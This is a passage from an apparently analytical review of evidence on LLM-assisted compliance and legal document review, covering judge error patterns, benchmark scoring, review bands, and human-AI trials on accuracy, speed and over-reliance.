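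Errors seem to cluster by requirement. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports on an LLM that graded answers against checklists with 130 lines in total. Five of those lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Almost all the errors were false acceptances. The LLM accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. A compliance tool with this pattern would raise few false alarms but miss many omissions.

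A good or bad impression on one criterion can also affect the scores on others, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found an average correlation of 0.26 between a judge's scores on different criteria after adjusting statistically for essay quality. The correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges, and such figures depend heavily on how researchers make the adjustment. If the same thing happens in compliance review, a tool may judge Fernhill's vague sentence more leniently because the rest of the notice is well drafted.

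Missed defects can cluster too. If a tool misses each of a notice's two defects 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, it will miss both 1% of the time. But if both defects are on the same page, the tool will miss them together whenever it fails to retrieve that page, and it could miss both as much as 10% of the time.

Running a second model is less of a safeguard than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine LLM judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. About half of the mistakes on those 51 items were false reports of a contradiction, which in a compliance review would be a false flag raised by every model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found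 that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Asking the same model again helps even less. When Mahmud took five answers from each of three models, more than 90% of the items received five identical votes, and majority voting did not improve accuracy.

### Scores and middle bands

A graded score can express doubt that a plain pass or fail can't. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely models' scores match those of legal experts. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as tools for credit scoring. Each excerpt concerned one article of the EU AI Act, for example the one on human oversight. Three experts rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings in writing. Ten models then did the same.

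The researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three experts' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest overall, matching the median exactly on 60% of the excerpts and falling within one point of it on 113 of the 120. Some models tended to score too high. OpenAI's o3 mini, for example, scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

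These results cover only the scores, since the researchers did not compare the models' explanations with the experts'. A model and the experts could both give a score of 2 because of problems in different parts of the text. Each article also contains several requirements, and the score doesn't show which of them is in doubt.

The median also hides disagreement. For one excerpt on credit scoring, the experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so the excerpt counts as very probably compliant in the benchmark, even though one expert considered that very unlikely. Averaging over articles would similarly hide a low score. A system with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 on five articles averages 4.2, which is above the cut-off of 4 that the researchers use for "compliant" in part of their analysis.

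A middle band sends doubtful cases to a person instead of averaging them away. In Atri's system, these are the pairs of rules and clauses whose scores fall between two cut-offs. Atri set the cut-offs on one part of the data so that the system would decide as many pairs as possible with an error rate of at most 2%, and then tested them on another part:

| | Standard training | Training with extra weight on positive pairs |
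|---|---|---|
| Pairs decided automatically | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| Errors among those pairs | 1.15% | 3.18% |
| Errors with a single cut-off for all pairs | 0.90% | 3.02% |

The second version exceeded the 2% limit, and neither version had a lower error rate on the pairs it decided than a single cut-off had on all pairs. Error rates are a poor guide here because positive pairs are so rare. A program that labelled every pair negative would be wrong only 0.6% of the time but would find none of the positive ones. Before the bands were introduced, the second version found 97.5% of the positive pairs and the first only 20%, so the second may well be more useful for screening despite its higher error rate.

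The tool also can't combine the bands for single clauses directly into a verdict on a contract. A low score means only that one clause does not show compliance with one rule, and another clause may show it. The tool first has to check whether any part of the contract satisfies each requirement, and then whether the contract satisfies all of them. Even a narrow review band can affect many documents. If 3.4% of findings, independently of one another, went to a person for review, 34% of documents with twelve requirements would have at least one such finding.

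Some tools rely on the language model to flag doubtful cases. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found that LLM judges often chose "supports" or "refutes" when the right answer was "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". This happened even though the instructions explained the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples. An empty "needs review" list is therefore weak evidence that a document has no borderline clauses.

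### A right verdict for the wrong reason

Suppose the tool misses the retention defect in Fernhill's notice but wrongly reports that the notice omits the right to complain. The verdict, "non-compliant", is still correct. Fernhill then rewrites a section that was fine and republishes the notice with the original defect. Someone who saw only the verdict could not tell that the findings behind it were wrong.

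In the batch of 1,000 notices, the tool correctly fails about 435. In about ten of these, it misses every real defect and fails the notice on false flags alone. In another 135 or so, it finds a real defect but also makes at least one mistake, such as a false flag or a missed second defect. The remaining 290 or so have twelve correct findings. A test that scored only the verdicts would count all 435 as successes.

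A study of law firms' invoices by Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), *Better Bill GPT*, shows how much such a test can hide. The researchers work for Onit, a company that sells software for managing legal bills. They took 50 real and synthetic invoices with 492 lines in total, and had a panel of nine experienced reviewers decide which lines broke the client's billing guidelines and which invoices to dispute. Six models and several groups of human reviewers then did the same task. Some of their scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

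| | Whole invoice | Individual lines |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Experienced lawyers (the best human group) | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Gemini and GPT-4o looked equally good on whole invoices, but Gemini was much better at finding the lines at fault. Claude was well behind GPT-4o on invoices and slightly ahead of it on lines. Comparing invoice scores with line scores is less reliable, because the researchers call the invoice scores both F-scores and accuracy, which are different measures.

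The study also suggests that people don't apply a strict rule when they judge the whole invoice. The reviewers could say whether they would dispute an invoice in practice, given factors such as the relationship with the law firm. They departed from the guidelines in about 20% of decisions, and their agreement with the panel rose from 72% to 78%.

The right reason is not always clear. The panel agreed closely on whether to dispute a line, but much less on why (a kappa of 0.33). Chip design has clearer answers, because a simulation can confirm a bug. In Mahmud's test, 94% of the explanations for 1,309 correctly flagged modules named the real defect, according to an audit done mostly by LLM judges. A person checked every explanation that the judges thought cited a non-existent defect. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained only 41%. It also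 rejected 41% of the correct modules, and a reviewer that flags so many will often be right by accident.

A correct result can also hide a faulty procedure. In CXBench, 80% of the customer-service runs that got the right outcome, such as a correctly filed dispute, failed the procedure check, for instance by omitting a notice the bank had to give. The figure is this high partly because Yu and colleagues chose a strict rule, under which one minor failure is enough to fail the check.

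Some benchmarks therefore give the verdict little weight. In the contract-review task of *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the overall verdict counts for 10% of the score, the list of violations for 40%, the reasons for 30% and the quoted evidence for 20%. Partial results also need care. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) accepts a prediction that a court "partially upheld" a claim for money only if details such as the amount and the start date for interest also match.

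### Defects that no single finding shows

A document can also be defective even when every separate finding about it is correct. Suppose section 3 of Fernhill's notice lists a mailing company in Chicago among the recipients of customer data, and section 5 states that no data leaves the EU. The check for requirement 5 finds a list of recipients, and the check for requirement 6 finds a statement about transfers. The notice passes both checks even though the two sections contradict each other.

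Contracts contain many such pairs. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) gives the example of a contract for the sale of a company with two clauses that are unremarkable when read alone. One states that the seller owns 100% of the shares, and the other, a warranty, states that the seller owns 90%.

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) measured how often models miss contradictions of this kind when the work is divided. The test used four long documents with four contradictions in each. In one contradiction, a clause capped the compensation a party would owe, while another removed the cap for data breaches. Either one model read the whole document, or five copies of it each read different sections and the system combined their reviews into one report. Nine of the ten models found most of the contradictions when they read the whole document, missing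 21% to 38%. When the sections were divided, the same nine missed 74% to 100%.

The instructions in these runs assigned sections that did not match the documents' structure. Fukui therefore repeated the test with corrected assignments, using one model and two of the documents. The model found 70 of 80 contradictions when it read the whole text and 12 when the work was divided, so the faulty assignments do not explain the drop.

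Fukui divided the document, but a compliance tool usually divides the list of requirements. The loss should be smaller in a tool like the loan-policy checker, which gives the model the whole application for every rule. A tool that retrieves a few pages per requirement is closer to Fukui's setup, because the model may never receive the two conflicting clauses together. Even with the whole text, a model asked only whether the notice lists the recipients is not prompted to compare that list with section 5.

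Other defects belong to the document as a whole. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of models on altered contracts, includes required disclosures placed where the parties are unlikely to find them. Privacy notices can have the same fault. Article 12 of the GDPR requires a company to give information in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, so a notice could contain all twelve items from Article 13 and still break the law because customers can't follow it.

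A tool can look for such defects by adding checks that cover the whole document, such as "no two sections contradict each other". These checks need different evidence from the others. A reviewer has to see both passages side by side to confirm a contradiction, and has to read all of a notice to judge whether it is easy to follow.

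## Requirement-by-requirement assistance compared with unaided review

Accurate findings help a reviewer only if they improve decisions or take less time to check than searching the file would. Testing this requires comparing people who have the tool with people who don't, on the same documents. Worledge and colleagues made that comparison with the Default Assistant, in a trial they believe may be the first on a legal task to find significant gains in both speed and accuracy.

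### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session and randomly divided them into two groups. All the students received 80 minutes of training, including practice reviews, and kept printed reference materials. The team designed the training with a court research attorney who specialises in default judgments. The groups then moved to separate rooms, and neither knew what the other was doing.

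Both groups worked on a website that showed the same case information, links to the case files, a countdown timer and a list of seven requirements, divided into sub-requirements. The assisted group also saw the tool's findings with their justifications, as well as the account number and the name of the creditor that had written off the debt, both of which the tool had found. The unaided group had to find everything in the files.

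Each student received 12 cases, with a limit of 10 minutes per case, and marked every sub-requirement as satisfied or not satisfied. If time ran out, the website recorded the unfinished items as satisfied. The analysis compares 204 evaluations from each group, paired by case. The total of 408 is about half of the 792 evaluations that 66 students with 12 cases each could have produced.

### Speed and accuracy

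The assisted students judged about 94% of the requirements correctly and the unaided students about 88%, a difference of 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0% in relative terms. The assisted group also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. Both differences were statistically significant. The assisted students were also slightly more confident, by 2.2 points on a 100-point scale, but that difference could be due to chance. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, an earlier version of the paper by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, gave the relative gain in accuracy as 5.6%, based on 217 evaluations per group. The later version excludes some cases, including nine that lacked three independent annotations.

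The published figures imply that the unaided students took about 49 seconds per requirement and the assisted students about 37. For seven requirements, that is 5.8 minutes per case without the tool and 4.3 with it. The court's attorneys already average about four minutes per case with a longer list of requirements, so the court can't use the trial to estimate how much time its staff would save. If the attorneys still spent four minutes per case, the tool might improve their decisions instead.

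The gains varied widely between requirements:

| Requirement | Unaided students | Tool alone | Assisted students | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment (date, evidence and four-year limit) | 78% | 87% | 88% | 47%* | 34%* |
| Balance when the creditor wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 62%* | 30%* |
| Defendant's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 48%* | 31%* |
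| Chain of companies that have owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 60% | 7% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 57% | 30%* |
| Amount requested is within the amount claimed | 90% | 93% | 91% | 5% | 24%* |

The last two columns compare assisted with unaided students, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

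The first three requirements had the largest gains in accuracy and among the largest savings in time. For all three, a reviewer must search many pages for a specific fact. Proof of agreement is usually in one predictable place, so a tool saves little searching. The chain of ownership takes more reasoning even after the reviewer has found the right pages. Worledge and colleagues suggest that such tools are most promising where checking an answer takes less time than finding it. If so, a reviewer of Fernhill's six-page privacy notice would gain less than a reviewer of a 55-page debt case.

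### Which errors the tool prevented

The assisted group's average accuracy of 94% is less impressive than it sounds because defects were rare in the sample. Each group made 1,428 decisions (204 evaluations of seven requirements each), and only 89 of these concerned a real defect. A student who marked every requirement "satisfied" would also have been right 94% of the time, without catching any defects.

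It therefore matters which errors the tool prevented. The published rates correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Unaided students | Assisted students |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 67 | 75 |
| Defects missed | 22 | 14 |
| Satisfied requirements wrongly rejected | 145 | 77 |
| Satisfied requirements accepted | 1,194 | 1,262 |

The assisted group made 76 fewer errors than the unaided group, with 68 fewer wrongful rejections and eight fewer missed defects. The tool mostly stopped novices from finding fault with good filings. Six of the eight additional defects the assisted group caught concerned the amount requested. It caught 12 of the 19 defects in the defendant's address, one fewer than the unaided group.

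The Los Angeles court has the opposite problem of letting too many defective filings through. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on the requirements in the audit, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The trial provides little evidence about defects that serious, which were present in 11 of the 204 evaluations. The unaided students rejected eight of these, and the assisted students rejected nine. The improvement was much clearer for defects that should have reduced the amount of the judgment, rising from 11 out of 18 to 17 out of 18.

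The trial counted unfinished items as "satisfied", which was usually right because most requirements were satisfied. If the slower, unaided group left more items unfinished, this rule raised its accuracy but made it miss more defects. The trial would then understate how much the tool improved accuracy and overstate how much it helped students catch defects.

### Getting all seven requirements right

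Small error rates on single requirements add up over a whole case, as they did in the batch of privacy notices. If errors on different requirements are independent, the chance that an unaided student gets all seven right is the product of the accuracies in the table:

0.78 × 0.86 × 0.85 × 0.88 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.42

The same calculation gives 59% for the tool alone and 63% for assisted students. Without the assumption of independence, the published accuracies allow the following range:

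| | If no two errors fall on the same case | If errors are independent | If errors overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided students | 19% | 42% | 78% |
| Tool alone | 49% | 59% | 87% |
| Assisted students | 56% | 63% | 88% |

The assisted students do best under all three assumptions, but only slightly better than the tool alone. They were more accurate than the tool on six of the seven requirements, but Worledge and colleagues did not find this advantage statistically significant. Under the independence assumption, more than a third of the assisted reviews would still contain at least one wrong finding, though some of those would reach the right outcome.

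### When the recommendation was wrong

The tool gave a wrong recommendation in about 104 of the 1,428 decisions. The assisted students corrected most of these but accepted some in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. This over-reliance occurred across the requirements but affected only a few cases in each. The students gained more from following correct advice than they lost by following wrong advice.

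Some of the apparent over-reliance may be ordinary variation between people, because the comparison is between two different students who reviewed the same case. A student who accepted a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it, even though the unaided student did not.

Under-reliance also caused errors. The assisted students made about 91 errors in total. If they corrected more than half of the 104 wrong recommendations, they accepted fewer than 52, so at least 39 or so of their errors must have come from rejecting correct recommendations. On the amount requested, the students would have been slightly more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. They caught 17 of the 18 defects there but wrongly rejected about 18 satisfied requirements, compared with 13 in the unaided group.

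The researchers also tested whether the tool made more errors for some groups of defendants than for others. They ran 155 cases eight times each, replacing the defendant's name with names associated with different races and genders. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The test covered only names, so it would not detect a bias linked to addresses or spending patterns.

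These findings come from people who used the tool for a few hours. After months of mostly correct recommendations, a court employee might check less carefully, or might learn which recommendations need the most attention. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court to find out which happens.

### What the checklist may have done by itself

The unaided students' screen listed every requirement and sub-requirement, while the court's standard procedure includes no explicit checklist. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the list may itself have improved accuracy, and cite a 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues on a checklist for surgical teams. The list could help explain why the unaided students rejected more defective cases than the court had.

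Other explanations are possible. The students had up to 10 minutes per case, more than twice what the court's attorneys usually spend. They also seem to have been stricter in general, since the unaided group wrongly rejected 18% of the cases that had no serious defect. The trial cannot separate these causes, because no group worked without the list. A printed copy of the list might give a court part of the improvement it hopes to get from an AI tool.

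No group received a single document-level verdict either. The trial compares findings on each sub-requirement with no findings at all, so it measures the effect of assistance but not whether its granularity mattered. For notices like Fernhill's, a test of granularity could give every reviewer the list of twelve requirements. One group would see only the list, a second would also see "non-compliant" with the relevant sentence from section 6, and a third would also see twelve separate findings with quoted evidence. Comparing the second and third groups would show what the finer division adds, and comparing them with the first would show what the tool adds.

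### Checking claims against a contract

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less encouraging result from an older experiment with a similar task. Participants with legal or administrative training had seven minutes per claim to decide whether a non-disclosure agreement supported it, contradicted it or did not discuss it. After a short delay, they could choose to see a small language model's answer and its confidence. Between 35 and 40 people took part in each of five versions of the experiment, and each person judged up to six claims.

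In every version, the assisted participants scored at least 9.5 F1 points below the model alone. They made errors of both kinds:

| | Claims that participants judged correctly |
|---|---|
| The model's answer was right | 76% to 87% |
| The model's answer was wrong | 14% to 28% |

When a participant and the model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time. Yet participants looked at the model's answer for only slightly more than half of the claims in the versions where the researchers counted this. Participants were moderately to highly confident on average, even when they were wrong. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model did not consistently help. These highlights differ from quoted evidence because they may not include the clause that settles the claim.

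The figures in the second row are probably too low. In a follow-up, participants saw only claims that the model had apparently got wrong. One of the researchers rechecked 29 of these and changed the official answer for 11, which raised the participants' F1 score on them from 34.9% to 79.4%. The recheck favoured the participants, because the researcher changed an answer only after agreeing with their reasoning. Still, some of the model's apparent errors were probably mistakes in the answer key.

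The experiment had no proper unaided group either. The only people who worked without the model were five pilot participants, who judged two claims each. All five were right about the claim on a short agreement, and four about the claim on a longer one. The main results therefore show that people using the model did worse than the model alone, but not whether they did better or worse than they would have without it.

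Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggested giving reviewers only the claims the model was likely to get wrong. They estimated that a perfect filter would send reviewers 11.3% of the claims, cut the human work from 123 hours to 14, and bring the combined score to 92.6%. The best filter they tested caught only 30% of the model's mistakes. Both the model and the filters are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

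### A chatbot without separate findings

*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that assistance may even make reviewers less accurate. In May 2025, 34 computer engineering students inspected software specifications for two simple video games, each with about 40 statements of what the program should do. They looked for nine kinds of defect, such as vague pronouns, subjective words and contradictions between statements. Each student did two inspections a week apart, one with ChatGPT and one without, and the order varied between students. Both times, they filled in the same spreadsheet, with a row for each statement and a column for each kind of defect.

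The students' F1 scores for finding defects were about 8% lower on average when they used ChatGPT. The ranges of plausible values for the two conditions overlapped, so the size of the loss is uncertain and could be zero. ChatGPT did not save time or change how well the students judged the seriousness of the defects they found.

Everyone had a checklist in both this experiment and the Default Assistant trial. The Default Assistant also placed a finding and its evidence next to each item, whereas the students using ChatGPT had to decide what to ask and transfer the answers to the spreadsheet themselves. The specifications were also short, so the students had to do little of the searching that accounts for the largest gains in the court trial. The experiment did not test either difference separately.

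Students who did their first inspection without ChatGPT improved by about 12% in the second, compared with about 7% for those who started with it. Broccia and colleagues take this as a sign that early use of the tool slowed learning. A compliance department that trains new reviewers with an AI tool could face the same problem, though a difference between two groups of 17 students is weak evidence.

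### A public-funding programme in Portugal

When a review tool is in regular use, researchers can rarely check every decision against a reliable answer. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for a Portuguese programme that reimburses households for energy-saving improvements. The programme received about 80,000 applications, with an average of 11 supporting documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items per application.

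The tool extracts values from the documents and compares them with what the applicant entered. If the invoice number on the form is 2015/111 and the number on the invoice is 2015/222, it shows both and flags the item for the reviewer to confirm manually. If the values match, it marks the item as needing no verification. This is fine-grained assistance on simple requirements, since most items involve comparing two values and little interpretation.

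Reviewer productivity rose by about 20% after the tool was introduced. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, and requests for clarification fell slightly, from 2.13 to 2.05 per application. Marques and colleagues attribute these changes to fewer mistakes and greater consistency. But the figures compare two periods without a control group, and the reviewers may have improved with practice. More lenient reviewing could also reduce appeals, because applicants have no reason to appeal against a payment they should not have received.

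The researchers also tested the tool on 200 applications, which involved about 7,000 checks. They concluded that reviewers could skip manual validation for about 76% of the checks, though this figure doesn't measure how many they actually skipped. The 76% includes outputs with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit, but a reviewer has to look at an output to notice such an error. Of all the outputs, 88% were accurate, and the tool rarely missed a real discrepancy.

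In a second programme, for companies that wanted to expand abroad, the same team's tool summarised applications of more than 50 pages. For past applications, which people had summarised without help, similarity between the reviewer's summary and the tool's averaged 0.77 out of a maximum of 1. Once reviewers had the tool, the average was 0.99. Marques and colleagues present this as better alignment, but it could also mean that reviewers accepted the drafts almost unchanged. The 0.99 average comes from only 11 applications, and neither figure measures whether the summaries were correct.

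### What reviewers report

Reviewers' own estimates of how much a tool helps can differ from what researchers measure. In the Portuguese reimbursement programme, some experienced reviewers put the time saved at up to 40%, about twice the average gain in productivity. The reviewers who had helped to develop the tool were the most enthusiastic. Others found it hard to use or lost confidence in it after seeing errors, even though these were usually minor mistakes or false alerts. Those who lost confidence could then miss the benefit of its correct findings.

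Measured time savings are not evidence of accuracy. In *LicenseGPT*, Tan, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) tested a specialised model with four intellectual-property lawyers, who reviewed the licences of public datasets to see whether a company could use the data in a commercial product. According to Worledge and colleagues, the lawyers saved substantial time, but the study did not quantify any change in accuracy. The lawyers may therefore have worked faster by checking less. Worledge and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz in which 59 law students completed legal drafting tasks. Access to GPT-4 made the students much faster but changed the quality of their work little or not at all. This experiment measured quality as well as speed, but for drafting rather than review.

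Interviews can show what kind of output would fit how people already work. For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the legal AI company Robin AI and at Amazon Web Services asked four lawyers how they review someone else's answer to a legal question. They ranged from juniors to lawyers with five years' experience after qualifying. One compares each sentence of the answer with the relevant part of the contract. Two others open the citations to check that the contract supports the answer. Enguehard and colleagues conclude that lawyers typically divide an answer into assertions, check whether each is correct and relevant, and then look for omissions.

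This supports giving separate findings with links to the evidence, although there were only four interviews, and the lawyers described their habits rather than being observed at work. They also described checks that such findings would not cover. One lawyer starts with a list of elements that should be present, so if a contract has five exceptions, the answer must include all five. Another searches the contract for keywords in case the answer has missed a relevant passage, then scrolls through the whole document. A third considers how separate provisions and definitions affect each other.

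## Whether finer detail changes what reviewers do

The *LeMAJ* interviews suggest that separate findings would suit how lawyers check, but they don't show that such findings would change anyone's decisions. No published experiment in compliance review appears to have compared how a single verdict and a justified finding on each claim or requirement affect those decisions. The closest evidence comes from experiments that compared finer and coarser presentations in other kinds of work.

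### Separate claims compared with ordinary citations

In one of these experiments, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026, *PaperTrail*) asked researchers at NASA to edit two drafts of about 300 words each, which an LLM had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the four papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism. The participants knew little or nothing about the papers beforehand, but could question a chatbot about them while editing.

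Each person used a different interface for each task. The ordinary one worked like the citations in commercial chatbots, where clicking a highlighted sentence brings up the source passage. The other, PaperTrail, split each of the chatbot's answers into claims and matched them with claims from the papers. It showed the supporting evidence, flagged claims that seemed to lack it, and listed relevant claims that the answer left out. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of moving from sentences to claims and listing omissions. Neither interface gave a single verdict on the whole text.

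The averages for the 26 participants in the analysis were:

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
| Usability of the interface | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | .838 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 | .137 |

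Reliance here means the similarity between the final text and the LLM's draft, where 1 means the participant changed nothing of substance. Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant. With PaperTrail, people trusted the LLM less and found the interface harder to use, but they still kept about three-quarters of the draft's wording.

Lower trust in the LLM is an improvement only if it was warranted, and the study doesn't show whether it was. In separate tests, PaperTrail's method for extracting claims recovered 62% of the reference claims in one dataset and 88% in another. Some of its warnings may therefore have resulted from claims it missed, and participants could not easily tell these warnings from those caused by real LLM errors.

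Finer marking can also raise trust. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tested six ways of showing how factual a response was, at the level of words or phrases. On average, participants trusted the model more with any of the six than with an unmarked response. But one group that started with higher trust lowered its ratings after seeing the marks, particularly those on phrases. Trust may depend on what the marks reveal as well as how fine they are.

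### Why editing did not follow trust

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three reasons why lower trust did not lead to more editing, and their published figures allow a rough test of each.

People may have paid less attention to the text because they had to learn a new interface in limited time. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and more than half of the participants mentioned the shortage of time. The system also took about 90 seconds on average to answer a new question. Yet people reported almost the same workload with both interfaces. If the effort of using PaperTrail had reduced editing, those who found it most demanding or least usable should have edited least. The correlations of reliance with workload (−0.11) and usability (0.16) are both slightly in the opposite direction, although with 26 people neither is distinguishable from zero.

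People may also have left the text alone because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of any serious problem. The researchers did not measure trust in the interface separately, so they can't rule this out. But if people were relying on PaperTrail to check the text for them, those who found it most usable should have edited least. That pattern appeared with ordinary citations, where usability and reliance had a correlation of 0.50, but almost disappeared with PaperTrail.

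The third suggestion is that the averages combine two opposite reactions. Some people may have trusted the LLM more because they could check it, and others less because they saw its errors. The published test statistic implies that individual changes in trust had a standard deviation of about one point, around an average fall of 0.54. If the changes followed a bell curve, about three in ten people would have trusted the LLM more with PaperTrail. Opposite reactions probably occurred, but ordinary variation between two different tasks could also produce them. Trust scores were spread almost equally widely with the two interfaces, but reliance scores varied more with PaperTrail (a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.21), which gives this explanation some support.

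Acting on doubt also took time and effort. The papers were 11 to 16 pages long, and a participant who distrusted a sentence still had to work out what to write instead. One participant said they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". A compliance reviewer who doubts a finding can just change "satisfied" to "not satisfied", so reviewers' decisions might follow their trust more closely, if they have time to confirm their doubts.

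A real improvement may also not have shown up in the reliance score, because the score counts edits regardless of their importance. Suppose a 300-word draft about Fernhill's notice wrongly states that the notice gives a retention period for browsing data. Inserting "not" would correct the error but lower the score only from 1 to about 0.99. Rewriting every sentence in a different style would lower it much further and could leave the error in place. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess the quality of the edited texts, so people using PaperTrail could have caught more errors, or fewer, without any change in the score.

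The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 participants, nearly a third. Some had finished each task in under ten minutes without using the system's features, some had entered gibberish, and others said the slow responses had kept them from engaging. The researchers made these decisions without looking at the main results, which reduces the risk of bias. Still, compliance departments worry about employees who accept a draft without opening any evidence, and the published averages leave such people out.

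Reviewers do sometimes open the evidence consistently. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, 64% of participants opened both available documents for every claim, and only three of 208 opened neither. Thorough checking was manageable with two documents per claim, whereas the NASA participants had four long papers and a whole draft to consider.

### Highlighted passages compared with summaries

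An older experiment found that finer assistance clearly improved law students' speed but not their accuracy. For *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) recruited 206 students from nine US law schools in early 2022. Each read three legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. One group worked unaided, one saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, one saw AI highlighting in the text, and one had both. The highlighting was darker on the words that had most influenced the model's summary.

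The unaided group took 1,338 seconds on average, or just over 22 minutes. Highlights alone cut this by about 30%, to 941 seconds. Summaries alone saved no time, and the group given both was slower than the group given only highlights. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups.

This result may not be due to finer detail, because the summary and the highlights also differed in other ways. The model wrote the summary as a new sentence, while the highlights marked the complaint's own words. The questions also favoured the highlights. For example, one was in which state a company had an address for service, which a single sentence about the whole lawsuit could hardly answer. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that a summary might help more with another task, such as finding relevant precedents.

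The reason for the time saving is also unclear. Students with highlights did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki et al., 2023), a companion paper based on the same experiment, reports that the highlights did not change how readers divided their time between parts of a complaint either. If the highlights did not guide students to the answers, it is hard to predict whether marking passages in a loan file would save a reviewer time.

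The experiment also can't show how either form of help affects over-reliance, because the researchers used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had judged ready for publication. Of the 100 complaints they considered, 58 qualified. The model predates today's LLMs. It belonged to Thomson Reuters, which employed two of the researchers, although the contract guaranteed their academic freedom.

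Earlier studies of highlighting in legal work gave mixed results. Nielsen and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlights based on the model's internal weights cut the average time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint. Highlights on words that also appeared in the summary saved no time. The study did not measure the quality of their work numerically, so faster checking could have meant less careful checking. The companion paper mentions an experiment by Branting and colleagues, in which highlights from a model that predicted legal outcomes did not clearly improve people's speed or accuracy.

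### Explaining one case or the model in general

Explanations can also differ in scope, covering either one case or the tool's general behavior. One explanation might be that Fernhill's notice failed because of a particular sentence in section 6, and another that the tool generally fails notices with no number in their retention section. Scope is separate from granularity, since either kind of explanation could support a single verdict or one of twelve findings.

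Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two online experiments in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications. Everyone saw an AI recommendation and the model's confidence in it. Some also saw how much each detail of the application contributed to the recommendation, while others saw a more general account of the model's behaviour, such as a rule.

When the recommendation was correct, the published coefficients imply these rates of correct decisions:

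| | General explanation | Explanation of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Low AI confidence | 49% | 59% |
| High AI confidence | 73% | 81% |

Explaining the individual case increased agreement with correct advice by eight to ten percentage points, while high model confidence increased it by more than 20. The confidence figure may not account for all of that increase, because applications on which the model was confident may also have been easier for people. Agreeing more often with correct advice also doesn't show better judgement by itself, since a person who accepted every recommendation would score 100% on this measure.

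Cases where the AI was wrong are more informative. Cau and Spano examined 133 decisions in which the AI was both wrong and unsure. Case-specific explanations reduced over-reliance from about 28% to 11% among people who do not particularly enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it from 17% to 24% among those who do.

The percentages in the study's text cannot be reproduced from its table of coefficients. The table implies much higher rates for the hiring task, with a fall from 81% to 62% in the first group and a rise from 67% to 80% in the second, though the direction of each change is the same. The difference between the groups was also only just statistically significant (p = .041). This evidence is too weak for a compliance department to choose explanations based on employees' personalities.

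### When a finer citation supports less

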